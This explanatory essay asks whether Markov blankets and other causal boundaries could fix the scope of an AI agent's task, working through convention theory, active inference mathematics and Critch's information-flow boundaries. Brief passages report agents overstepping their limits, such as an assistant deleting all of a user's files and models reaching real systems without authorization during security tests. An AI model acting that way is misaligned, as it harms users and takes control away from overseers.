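# Can Markov blankets and other causal boundaries set the limits of an AI agent's task?

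## The limits of a task and the idea of a physical boundary

An AI agent is a program that does a job by taking actions, such as reading files, sending messages, running other programs or, if it controls a robot, moving objects. Whoever gives it a job also has to decide how much of the world the job concerns. People normally set these limits by convention, through job descriptions, permissions and ownership. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have looked for a firmer basis in the causal structure of the world. A cell has a membrane and an animal has a skin, and nearly everything that enters or leaves passes through that layer. Researchers usually describe such a layer mathematically as a Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. Active inference, a theory of how organisms persist, also uses Markov blankets to mark the edges of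 living things. If boundaries like these exist regardless of what people say about them, an AI could perhaps find them itself and keep its work inside them.

The walls of a room do not settle the limits of a task set there. Suppose four people share a flat, and one of them tells a household robot to tidy the kitchen. A pan of beans soaking on the counter might be cooking or might be mess. The fridge holds half a sandwich with a flatmate's name on it. Three of the kitchen's mugs are on a desk in somebody's bedroom, and the rubbish bin is in the yard. A letter on the table is in the kitchen, but the robot should not open it to find out whether it is junk. The flatmates can sort nearly all of these cases without thinking. They go by who owns what, what the household usually does, and what the person who asked had any right to permit.

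The task domain is the part of the world that a job is about, as the people who give the job understand it. Scope is what an agent may consider, use and change while doing the job. In the flat, the bedroom mugs belong to the task domain even though they are outside the room. The broom in the hall cupboard is within the robot's scope, although nobody asked the robot to tidy it.

AI developers currently set an agent's scope by agreement. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an agent may act on its own only within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope specifies which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, an assistant arranging a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000, a deadline of 24 hours and the use of one saved travel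 account, and asks the user to confirm these before it books anything. The agent must keep to the agreed scope even when going outside it seems good for the user. In OpenAI's example of failure, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The agent can't tell clutter from work by the layout of the disk, so it has to learn the difference from people.

Agreements also fail when the people who make them misunderstand each other. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so no boundary in the network matched the limit people had in mind for the test.

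### Why alignment researchers want modest agents

The idea of an agent that keeps to its task predates current AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "domesticity". Danaher (2014) quotes and discusses his reasoning in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*. Bostrom argues that it is hard to say what a very capable system should do in the world at large, since that would mean settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise. Saying what it should do in one situation might be feasible, so designers could try to give the system a motive to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Bostrom counts this as a way of choosing a system's motives, and separates it from capability control, which limits what a system is able to do. A domestic agent stays within its context because it has no wish to act outside it. The standard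 example is an oracle, a system whose only goal is to answer questions correctly.

*Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, explains that domesticity is attractive because a system that deals with a smaller world needs a shorter list of instructions. Domesticity also works well with physical containment, since a contained system of this kind would have no motive to escape. A commenter on the guide was surprised that Bostrom found domesticity promising, given that he had argued elsewhere that modest goals can have far-reaching consequences. A powerful system told to make exactly ten paperclips may cover the universe with computing equipment, because it can never be quite certain that there are ten and more checking always makes it slightly more certain. Danaher raises the same problem for oracles, because correct answers may take a great deal of computing power. A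 small task domain is therefore not enough. The limit has to cover means as well as ends, which makes it a limit on scope.

Danaher then states the worry that leads towards physical boundaries. The system's concept of a small, constrained area has to match ours, and making it match is a separate engineering problem. For example, a system might model the flat in terms of heat, moisture and food for microbes. Its nearest equivalent to "the kitchen" might include the drain and the extractor duct, and it would treat the name on the sandwich as a patch of ink. Such a system could stay strictly within a small region and still throw out somebody's lunch.

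How much this matters depends on the kind of mind. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants for its models, the company writes that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because human text plays a large part in its training. This is a developer's expectation, not a measurement, but it seems reasonable, and it makes the worry less pressing for language models than for the machine Bostrom had in mind. It doesn't remove the worry, because the assistant that wipes the desktop may know what a desktop is and still have misjudged the limits of its task in that one case. A boundary that any competent mind would draw in the same place would therefore still be useful.

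### What makes a limit conventional

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is still arguably the received view. Lewis's account starts with coordination problems, in which people do better by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Some groups greet each other with a handshake, others with a bow or a kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if everyone settles on the same one.

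The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the full definition. A regularity R in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if the following hold and the group has common knowledge of them (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
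- everyone has about the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is another regularity R′, incompatible with R, and everyone would prefer that all conform to R′, provided that at least all but one do.

The last clause requires the rule to be arbitrary. In the flat, R might be "clean pans go on the left-hand shelf" and R′ "clean pans go on the right-hand shelf". A robot that studied only the shelves would find no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

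Ownership, which settles the sandwich case, fits the definition less well. David Hume treated property as a convention that leaves each person in secure possession of what they have. The economist Robert Sugden, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, models property as a contest over a good in which each side can fight or give way. If fighting is harmful enough, the rule "fight if you already hold it, otherwise give way" can sustain itself once people expect each other to follow it. But the rule breaks Lewis's fourth clause, because someone who defends their own possessions would prefer that others give way rather than defend theirs. Both kinds of case fit a broader definition, in which a convention is a shared practice that could have been different and that people keep up because they expect each other to follow it.

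A fact that depends on convention is still a fact. The sandwich belongs to a particular flatmate, even though a practice makes this true, and a robot that threw it away would have made a mistake about the world. Convention may also come in degrees. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has proposed measuring how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and on that view almost everything is at least somewhat conventional. For example, the habit of cooking in one room with a drain and a vent is less arbitrary than the order of the shelves.

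### Lines people draw and lines they find

*The Formal Ontology of Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) draws a philosophical distinction between bona fide and fiat boundaries that fits the kitchen well. A bona fide boundary follows a physical gap or a difference between the two sides in, for example, material, colour or electric charge. The surface of a body is one, and so are the edges of the organs and cells inside it. A fiat boundary exists because people have drawn it. The equator is one, and so are property and county lines, at least where they ignore the terrain, as the straight edges of Colorado and Wyoming do. In a later chapter, Smith classes coastlines, like the skin, as bona fide.

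People can have good reasons for drawing a fiat boundary. Trade, harbours and climate gave them reasons to mark off a "North Sea", but they had no comparable reason to mark off a "Middle Sea" between Bermuda, the Azores and Gotland. Many boundaries are also part fiat and part physical. A border that begins as a line on a map becomes partly physical as people add posts, watchtowers and barbed wire. A kitchen's boundary is mixed in the same way, because builders put the walls where somebody had decided the kitchen should be, and the walls then stopped smells and noise.

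Smith and Varzi describe other features of fiat objects that task domains share. A fiat object can be scattered. Polynesia is a single object made of islands separated by wide stretches of ocean, and the contents of the shared kitchen are scattered in the same way when three mugs are in a bedroom. Fiat objects can also share an edge exactly, as two neighbouring plots of land do, but two physical bodies cannot. When people shake hands, the particles where their hands meet belong to one hand or the other only statistically. Even skin is therefore a sharp boundary only when viewed from a certain distance, which is one reason to require that nearly all influence, rather than all of it, pass through a causal boundary.

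Bona fide boundaries differ from causal ones. Smith and Varzi define bona fide boundaries by difference and discontinuity, whereas a causal boundary is a layer through which all, or nearly all, causal influence between an inside and an outside passes. A coastline is a clear discontinuity, but rain, crabs, boats and spray can cross it anywhere, without passing through a gate or channel. Conversely, the software barrier between two programs on one chip may control nearly everything that passes between them without corresponding to any surface in the silicon. Determining whether something is a causal boundary requires examining how influence travels, which takes some probability theory.

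### Screening off and the Markov blanket

A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The variable at the tail of an arrow is called a parent and the one at its head a child. An influence is direct if it doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph, though a more detailed graph might show variables in between.

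Two variables E and V are independent when learning one leaves the odds on the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable B when the same holds among cases that share a value of B:

P(E, V | B) = P(E | B) × P(V | B)

B then screens off V from E: once one knows B, E gives no further information about V. Conditional mutual information turns this yes-or-no condition into a quantity. Write H for uncertainty in bits, so that a fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit. Then

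I(V; E | B) = H(V | B) − H(V | B, E)

is the number of bits that E still tells us about V once we know B. It is zero exactly when B screens off V from E.

Three coins in a chain, E → B → V, show how this works. Let E, the environment, be a fair coin. B, the boundary, copies E correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite face. V, the interior ("viscera" in Critch's definition of a boundary by information flow), copies B in the same way. V matches E if both copies succeed or both fail, so the chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Knowing E reduces the uncertainty about V from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so E and V share 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. Given B, E and V share no information, because the only thing that still affects V is a copying error unrelated to E.

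With a leak, V copies E directly one time in ten and otherwise copies B as before. Someone who knows only B can still predict V with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. For someone who also knows E, the uncertainty depends on whether E and B agree. When they agree, which happens nine times in ten, V matches B with probability 0.91 and the uncertainty is 0.436 bits. When they disagree, V matches B with probability 0.81 and the uncertainty is 0.701 bits. The weighted average is 0.463 bits, so knowing E as well as B reduces the uncertainty by about 0.006 bits.

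| | V depends on B alone | V copies E directly one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that V matches E | 0.82 | 0.838 |
| Bits that E and V share | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Bits left once one knows B | 0 | 0.006 |
| Chance that V matches E when B has E wrong | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The last two rows show that the leak is small in bits, under 2% of what E and V share, but nearly doubles the chance that E gets through when B carries the wrong value of E. The number of bits is small because B usually carries the same message anyway. It measures how much better an observer could predict V, not how much the leaked influence matters to whatever is inside.

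The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket to identify every variable that bears on an inference about a chosen set of variables. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes the blanket of a set of variables in a causal graph as their parents, their children, and the other parents of their children. Given the blanket, the chosen set is independent of everything else in the graph. In the chain of coins without the leak, the blanket of V is B alone.

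A Markov blanket includes the children's other parents because knowing a common effect can make independent causes dependent. Suppose we toss two fair coins independently, and a bell rings whenever they match. Anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin is heads knows that the other is heads too. Once we know whether the bell rang, the coins share one bit of information. A blanket for the first coin that contained the bell but not the second coin would therefore fail to screen off the first coin from the second.

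Some writers use "Markov blanket" for any set that does the screening and "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set; Beck and Ramstead use the two names interchangeably. They also caution that a blanket in a system indicates one possible way of dividing it into two interacting parts "and nothing else". The recipe works for any set of dots in a graph, even an arbitrary one such as a kettle and a neighbour's cat. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) accordingly separates two uses of the idea. Pearl blankets are tools for reasoning with a model. Friston blankets, named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are supposed to be real edges of real things. The paper argues that Pearl blankets are well founded but can settle few philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets could settle more but need strong theoretical assumptions. Replacing the limits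 of a task with a blanket would require a Friston blanket.

A variable can also pass the statistical test for a screen without blocking any causal influence. Suppose B copies E without error, while V copies E directly and has no connection to B. Anyone who knows B also knows E, so E adds nothing further about V, and the conditional mutual information between E and V given B is exactly zero. B is therefore a perfect screen by the statistical test, even though all of E's influence on V bypasses it and changing B by hand would not change V. A thermometer fixed outside an open window is similar. Its reading may tell you all you need to know about the air coming in, but it does not keep any of that air out. The bell example shows the opposite mismatch, since the two coins share a full bit of information given the bell, although no causal path runs from either coin to the other.

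A causal boundary may also fail to show up in the statistics of a single moment. Beck and Ramstead consider systems in which inside and outside influence each other only through a boundary. Given the boundary's whole history, the histories of the inside and the outside are statistically independent. They are generally still dependent given only the boundary's state at one moment, even after the system has settled into a steady pattern, because something that passed through earlier may have left traces on both sides that the boundary no longer holds. Observed correlations are therefore evidence for a causal boundary, but establishing one requires knowing what would happen if somebody intervened.

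### Would different minds find the same line?

Even a real boundary would be of little use if only human beings noticed it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that an AI would notice it too. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would form because the structure of the world favours it. The hypothesis is that what matters about a system from far away usually fits into a short summary, and that very different minds will use much the same summaries.

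*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the link between the two with a hidden quantity of their own, called a latent, which must screen off X₁ from X₂. The paper proves that Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially screens itself off from X₂, or he might use X₂, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from either. The standard example is temperature in a gas at equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas reveals the same temperature, and given the temperature, the fine details of separate chunks are independent.

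The theorem is sound, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. A robot in a kitchen would not start with such a division, and choosing one is a large part of finding a boundary. Also, some pairs of observables have no latent that passes both tests.

As evidence that minds converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point to babies who learn a word from a handful of examples, neural networks that contain concepts people can recognise, and separately trained networks whose parts researchers can graft together. *Abstractions are not Natural* offers a rival explanation, that minds converge because they are alike and not because the world forces them to. The examples fit both explanations, because babies have the same sort of brain as the adults who teach them, and today's networks learn largely from what people have written and photographed.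 For systems trained that way, the dispute may matter little in practice, since the concepts are shared under either explanation. It matters much more for a system whose training has taken it far from human data.

The temperature of the kitchen passes the redundancy test fairly well. The ownership of an unlabelled mug fails it, because no piece of the mug reveals whose it is. But the flatmates all know, and any of them could tell you. Lewis's common knowledge is a form of redundancy in which the copies are stored in people. A mind that studied the household closely enough could probably learn its conventions as reliably as it learns the temperature. However, it would have learned them from the people, and a causal boundary was appealing because one could find it without asking them.

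### What a causal boundary would have to do

For a causal boundary to take over the work of a task domain, it would have to meet five requirements.

1. An agent can locate it without human say-so. The agent may use instruments, data and experiments, but nobody may first have to point and say "this thing here". *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an introduction to the alignment work, takes as its main premise that a meaningful causal separation between people and their surroundings exists and that an outsider can observe it. It suggests that an AI might detect the blankets by causal discovery, the inference of a causal graph from data.

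2. It is unique, or it ranks above its rivals. The robot in the flat is surrounded by candidates: the cupboard, the room, the flat, the building, and the skin of each person in it. If several pass the test equally well and people have to pick one, the choice meets Lewis's last clause and the limit is conventional after all. A ranking would be enough, provided that the ranking did not itself depend on what people happened to want from the job.

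3. It lasts at least as long as the job does. Somebody opens the kitchen door, and influence that had to pass through walls now passes through a gap. A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* uses the example of a grasshopper. When it jumps, the places that made up its blanket are empty air, so either the blanket changes its members at every moment or it has to take in everywhere the grasshopper might go.

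4. It covers what the task covers. The bedroom mugs have to fall inside and the letter outside, or the boundary marks the limits of some other job. This is a separate demand from the first three, because an agent could find a perfectly real, unique and lasting boundary around the wrong thing. An electrician has a skin, and the job does not end there.

5. It gives the agent a reason to stay within it. Conventions have some claim to do this. Lewis argued that once a practice exists, people know that others expect and prefer them to follow it, and that this ordinarily gives them a reason to. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that such reasons tend to accompany conventions without being part of what a convention is. A membrane starts from a weaker position than either of them describes, since the bare fact that influence passes mainly through a certain layer involves nobody's expectations.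 A surgeon cuts through skin and does right; a burglar who comes in by the door has used the proper channel. A wall thick enough to stop the robot would keep it in the kitchen without giving it any reason to stay, but that is capability control, and Bostrom's domestic agent was supposed to stay of its own accord.

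## Markov blankets as the edges of living things in active inference

Active inference offers the most developed account of a boundary that would exist whether or not people drew it. Pearl's Markov blanket is defined on a graph whose arrows never form a loop, but Friston applied the idea to systems that change over time and act back on their surroundings. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argues that any system with a blanket will appear to keep itself intact, and that blankets are almost inevitable wherever things affect only their near neighbours. If so, everything alive in the shared flat, including the flatmates and the mould on the bread, already has an edge that a robot could discover.

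### Four kinds of state

Friston sorts the variables of a system into four groups. Internal states make up the interior, which in a cell is the chemistry inside the membrane, and external states are everything outside. The blanket between them consists of sensory states and active states. Sensory states respond to the outside and affect the inside, but the inside does not directly affect them. Active states carry influence the other way, from inside to outside, and are not directly affected by the outside. Friston suggests that in a cell, the surface of the membrane could supply the sensory states, and the protein filaments that support it from within could supply the active ones.

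With E for external states, S for sensory, A for active and V for internal, the scheme amounts to four equations of motion:

dE/dt = f_E(E, S, A) + noise

dS/dt = f_S(E, S, A) + noise

dA/dt = f_A(S, A, V) + noise

dV/dt = f_V(S, A, V) + noise

The left side of each line is a rate of change, and f stands for whatever rule sets it. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a review of the theory by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), specifies that each group has its own separate noise. V does not appear in the first two lines and E does not appear in the last two, so inside and outside can influence each other only through S and A, which makes this the strictest form of causal boundary. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement a perception-action interface.

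Ramstead and colleagues stress that an interface is a boundary in the space of possible states, which only sometimes coincides with a physical boundary. For example, the activity of the retina and the movements of the eye could together form the interface between a person's visual cortex and a mug across the room.

### Why there should be a blanket at all

Friston's argument starts from short-range forces. If two parts of a system are too far apart to affect each other directly, any influence between them must pass through the parts in between, and Friston concludes that these parts form a Markov blanket. The pattern of connections must also change slowly compared with the states themselves. A cell's surface qualifies, but a candle flame does not, because the gas streaming off it destroys any arrangement of molecules almost at once.

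To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems. Each had its own position and chemistry, and its chemistry responded only to subsystems within a distance of one. After 2,048 seconds of simulated time, Friston listed which subsystems had interacted during the last 256 seconds. He took the eight most densely interconnected as the interior and used Pearl's recipe to find their blanket, which contained 38 subsystems and left 82 outside. The blanket's active subsystems lay close around the interior and supported the sensory ones, much as a cell's skeleton supports its membrane. When Friston stopped the interior, active or sensory subsystems from influencing their neighbours' chemistry, the structure fell apart.

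The soup shows that a compact, self-maintaining cluster can form without anybody designing it. Friston found that activity inside the cluster predicted the movement of some subsystems outside, which establishes that inside and outside depend on each other. He did not test the claim about screening off, which would require checking whether that dependence disappears once the state of the blanket is known. He also chose to count eight subsystems as the interior.

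The free energy principle starts from Friston's assumption that, over a long run, the share of time a system spends in each state settles to a fixed value. These shares make up the system's steady state. The surprise of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so being out of water is a very surprising state for a fish. Free energy is surprise plus a measure of how far the probabilities encoded in the interior differ from the true probabilities of external states. Since this difference can't be negative, free energy is never lower than surprise. According to the principle, a thing with a blanket behaves as if it kept its free energy low, and therefore as if its interior were inferring the external states.

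Friston starts with a Markov blanket and derives the appearance of inference from it, so a reader could reject the talk of inference altogether and still accept that cells have blankets. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove by counterexample that the central lemma of that derivation is wrong when taken at face value, but the claim that cells have blankets does not depend on the derivation.

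### Cells, organs and organisms

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) extend the account from cells to whole organisms. Cells with blankets make up organs with blankets, and organs make up organisms. The nesting extends down to organelles and DNA and up to social and ecological surroundings. Their main reason is that if we can tell two organs or two people apart, each must have a blanket. This looks more like a definition of a thing than an empirical finding. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that nested blankets emerge on their own, and leave that to simulations. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* is also fairly cautious, and concludes that the same organisation "may be evident at any level of biological structure".

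On this account, a blanket can extend beyond the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater using air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs on its abdomen. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not maintain itself without them. By the same reasoning, an insulin pump might belong to the boundary of the person wearing it, which seems a sensible result for a robot that must not interfere with people's bodies. Blankets can also change during a life. Most of a caterpillar's body breaks down into undifferentiated cells inside the chrysalis before the butterfly forms, and Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one organism with a succession of blankets.

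The account covers some things that are plainly not alive. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step because each moves the beam slightly, and Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the beam as the Markov blanket between the clocks. They separate clocks from organisms by distinguishing "mere" active inference from an "adaptive" kind, which requires a model of what different actions would lead to. Friston had already granted that one system may contain many blankets, and conjectured that those of living things have the lowest entropy, meaning roughly that they vary least. He notes that low entropy can't be the whole answer, since a petrified stone has it too. A robot with nested blankets therefore has many possible edges, and the theory has no settled way of ranking them.

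### An interface is not yet a blanket

All of this assumes that an interface is a Markov blanket. The four equations allow E and V to influence each other only through S and A. For S and A to screen off E from V, E and V must also be independent at steady state, given the present values of S and A. The equations do not guarantee this, because those present values may contain no information about what passed through S and A earlier.

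Suppose a household robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push a chair against the wall, and stores the result in memory. A minute later, its motors are idle and its camera faces the other way, whichever way the coin landed. The memory is an internal state, the position of the chair is an external state, and the motors and camera form the interface. The present state of the interface doesn't show where the chair is, but the memory does. The internal and external states therefore share one bit of information even when the state of the interface is known exactly, although the robot affected the chair only through its motors. Any system whose internal states retain information about the world that its interface no longer shows will also break the Markov blanket condition, which is a difficulty for a theory of minds.

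Gaussian steady states allow a precise test for a Markov blanket. The variables jointly follow a bell curve, so their covariances capture all the dependence between them. Two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix is zero. S and A therefore form a Markov blanket at steady state if and only if every entry of the inverse matrix that links an external variable to an internal one is zero.

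A small system shows how an interface can fail this test. Let E, S and V be single numbers, leave out A, and let S push both of the others:

dE/dt = −E + S + noise

dS/dt = −S + noise

dV/dt = −V + S + noise

This fits the four-way scheme, which allows sensory states to act on the outside as well as the inside. If the noise on each line is equally strong and we choose units so that S has a variance of 1, then E and V each have a variance of 1.5 and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. The entry for E and V in the inverse covariance matrix is −1/6. The correlation between E and V is 1/3, and conditioning on the current value of S reduces it only to 1/5. Some correlation remains because S pushed both of them the same way a moment ago and has changed since.

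The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Let V push E up while E pushes V down, with nothing in between:

dE/dt = −E + gV + noise

dV/dt = −V − gE + noise

The two variables tend to drive each other in a cycle. If their noise is equal, they are uncorrelated at any single moment, however strong the coupling g is. A third variable unrelated to either would then pass the steady-state test as a perfect Markov blanket between them, even though all their influence on each other bypasses it.

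Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other in general, with counterexamples in both directions even among linear systems with Gaussian steady states. They also pointed out that publications on the free energy principle had used the name "Markov blanket" for both. To try to connect the two conditions, some later versions of the theory forbid certain circulating flows between the four groups, like the one between E and V in the last example. Biehl and colleagues show that this extra assumption, together with the four equations, removes the direct effect of sensory states on the interior and of active states on the outside. The groups then form a chain, E–S–A–V, and it is doubtful whether S should still be called "sensory".

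### How often do the two coincide?

A theorem that two conditions can come apart leaves open how often they do. Aguilera and colleagues took up this question for the simplest systems that could represent an organism and its surroundings: linear equations with noise and weak couplings between the variables. Write C_ES for the strength with which S acts on E, and likewise for the other pairs. To a first approximation the troublesome entry of the inverse matrix is zero. At the next level of accuracy, with one variable in each group and noise of unit strength, it is

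−¼ (C_ES C_VS + C_EA C_VA)

Each product is non-zero when one part of the interface acts on both sides. The two products may cancel, or both may be zero. Both are zero, for example, in a one-way loop where the outside drives the senses, the senses drive the interior, the interior drives the actions and the actions drive the outside, because no part of the interface acts on both sides. Even when the products cancel or are both zero, stronger couplings generally break the blanket unless they are perfectly symmetric. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that this condition and the ban on circulating flows hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They add that we should not expect symmetric exchange in living things, which regulate the matter and energy they exchange with their surroundings.

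When couplings are weak, little correlation remains between E and V once S is known, but this is mostly because weak coupling makes all the variables nearly independent, not because S separates them. In the small system above, reducing both couplings from 1 to 0.1 lowers the remaining correlation to about 0.0025, but the correlation before accounting for S is then only about 0.005. In that system, exactly half of the covariance between E and V remains once S is known, whatever the strength of the couplings.

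Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to Aguilera and colleagues and agreed with them that an interface does not in general produce a blanket. They then worked out exactly when it does. For linear systems their starting point is the matrix equation

J = (Q − Γ)H

J contains the direct influences, Γ gives the strength of the noise, H is the inverse covariance matrix, and Q describes the circulating part of the motion. If V has no direct influence on E, the entry H_EV is zero if and only if the products Q_Ei H_iV sum to zero over every variable i outside the group E. In the small system with S in the middle, Q_ES is 0.5 and H_SV is −1/3. Their product is −1/6, which is the entry that kept the interface from being a blanket. If nothing circulates between the groups, every product is zero and the interface is a blanket.

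Their condition leads to a more hopeful argument about large systems. If each variable in a system of thousands interacts with only a few neighbours, so that most entries of Q and H are zero, the non-zero entries of Q will rarely line up with those of H, and the sum will probably vanish. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that this depends on assumptions about real systems. The assumption about H is strong because each zero in H is already a conditional independence. Assuming that H is mostly zeros therefore means assuming that screening off is common, which cannot be established just by listing which parts touch.

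Others have made the claim more boldly. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, reports a mathematical proof that the probability of finding a Markov blanket between a system's parts approaches 1 as the system grows. The proof concerns "soft" blankets, which may leak. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket and tends to zero as the system grows. The published version of *On Bayesian mechanics* states that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets".

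A soft blanket can still serve as a causal boundary, since a boundary only has to carry nearly all the influence. But neither an index close to zero nor a small number of bits shows that the influence bypassing the boundary is harmless. And if nearly every large system with local interactions has soft blankets between its parts, finding one does little to single out a cell, a flatmate or a kitchen.

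### From moments to histories

A different reply, in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024), defines a thing by a blanket over paths, the complete histories of its variables during some period, instead of over their present values. The condition has the same form as before, except that each letter now stands for a whole history. Once we know the full histories of S and A, the inside and the outside are each a system responding to a known input. Their noises are separate, so we can learn nothing more about one history from the other.

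This fixes all three examples. The log of the robot's motors shows whether it pushed the chair, so the robot's memory adds no further information. The history of S accounts for everything that E and V have in common. The circling pair correctly fails the test, because each one's movements follow the other's and the history of an unrelated third variable can't explain that.

Inside and outside are independent given the boundary's history under two conditions. First, they must not start with something in common that the boundary never recorded, such as a memory of where the chair stood before the log began. Second, no single part of the boundary may respond directly to both sides. The four-way equations meet the second condition because only the outside drives S and only the inside drives A. But Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, like Beck and Ramstead, also give a three-part version with one undivided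 boundary that both sides can drive, and they say that independence follows there too, which is not true in general. For example, if the two clocks' swings are at all irregular, somebody who knows how the beam moved and how one clock pushed it can work out roughly how the other clock pushed it. The beam works like the bell that rings when two coins match, so it is not a Markov blanket between the clocks, even over their whole histories.

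Beck and Ramstead concede that the older, steady-state kind of blanket is "rarely realized, even in systems that have actual blanket structure". This does not strictly contradict the 2022 claim that blankets are ubiquitous, which was about softened blankets. But earlier methods looked for approximate blankets in the steady state, which by Beck and Ramstead's account is a poor place to look. Their method instead follows a boundary through time. They also count flames among the things that can have a blanket, whereas Friston ruled out the candle in 2013.

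The four equations are therefore the version that could serve as a physical boundary, and independent histories are evidence that they hold. The steady-state condition is unsuitable because, under it, a robot that remembers moving a chair would have no boundary, while a bystander between two things that drive each other directly would count as a boundary between them. Histories can also mislead, since a sensor that copied the outside without error would hide any influence that bypassed it. An agent would also have to watch a boundary for some time to recognise it from histories. The four equations allow no direct influence between inside and outside, which is stricter than any real membrane. X-rays pass through skin and leave hardly a trace on it, so a usable definition also has to measure how much influence gets past the boundary.

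## Critch's definition of a boundary by information flow

In his post *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the alignment researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". "Approximate" means that some influence may leak past the boundary, and the definition measures this leakage. "Directed" means that the boundary has separate channels for outgoing and incoming influence. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its interior from everything else, and whose boundary and interior together make decisions that maintain this separation.

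### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present one. Each state is a complete description of the world, with no detail left out. It divides into four parts that together cover everything and count nothing twice:

- E, the environment;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls (the system's perceptions);
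- A, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls (the system's actions);
- V, the interior.

For one of the flatmates, P might be the state of the eyes and ears, A the state of the muscles, V the rest of the body, and E everything else, including the robot. The parts do not have to be separate regions of space.

A perfect boundary rules out four direct influences from one step to the next: from E to V, from E to A, from V to E and from V to P. Friston's four equations rule out the same four, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), a more recent paper on active inference, keeps this division. Critch assumes that real systems will have some of each forbidden influence, and measures how much:

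Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the value at the next step. Infiltration is the number of bits of information that the present environment adds about the next interior and the next actions, once we know the present interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the present interior adds about the next perceptions and the next environment, once we know everything outside the interior. Agg combines all the steps into a single number, and Critch leaves open whether it should be an average, an average that gives later steps less weight, or the maximum. If one bit leaks in only one of a thousand steps, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit, so the maximum is the better choice when the concern is a single injection.

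Because each direction has its own measure, a boundary can block flow in one direction and let it through in the other. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant describes keeping information in as protecting privacy, and keeping outside control out as protecting free will. The blanket over histories that Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use can't distinguish the two directions, because its condition stays the same if you swap inside and outside.

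Comparing one step with the next also avoids the problem memory causes for steady-state blankets. If a robot remembers pushing a chair, its memory shares a bit of information with the chair's position. But the robot's present memory already predicts its next memory, and the chair's present position predicts its next position. Knowing the chair's present position therefore doesn't improve a prediction of the robot's next memory, and vice versa, so infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

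### A leak of 0.046 bits

Suppose the interior holds a single bit. At each step it takes a new value by a fair coin flip, except that a quarter of the time a bit in the environment sets it directly. The environment bit is itself a fair coin, and P carries no trace of it. The next interior bit then agrees with the environment bit with probability

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

Someone who knows only V, A and P has one full bit of uncertainty about the next interior bit. Someone who also knows E has

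−0.625 log₂ 0.625 − 0.375 log₂ 0.375 ≈ 0.954 bits

The infiltration is the difference, about 0.046 bits per step. If nothing leaks outward, the exfiltration is zero.

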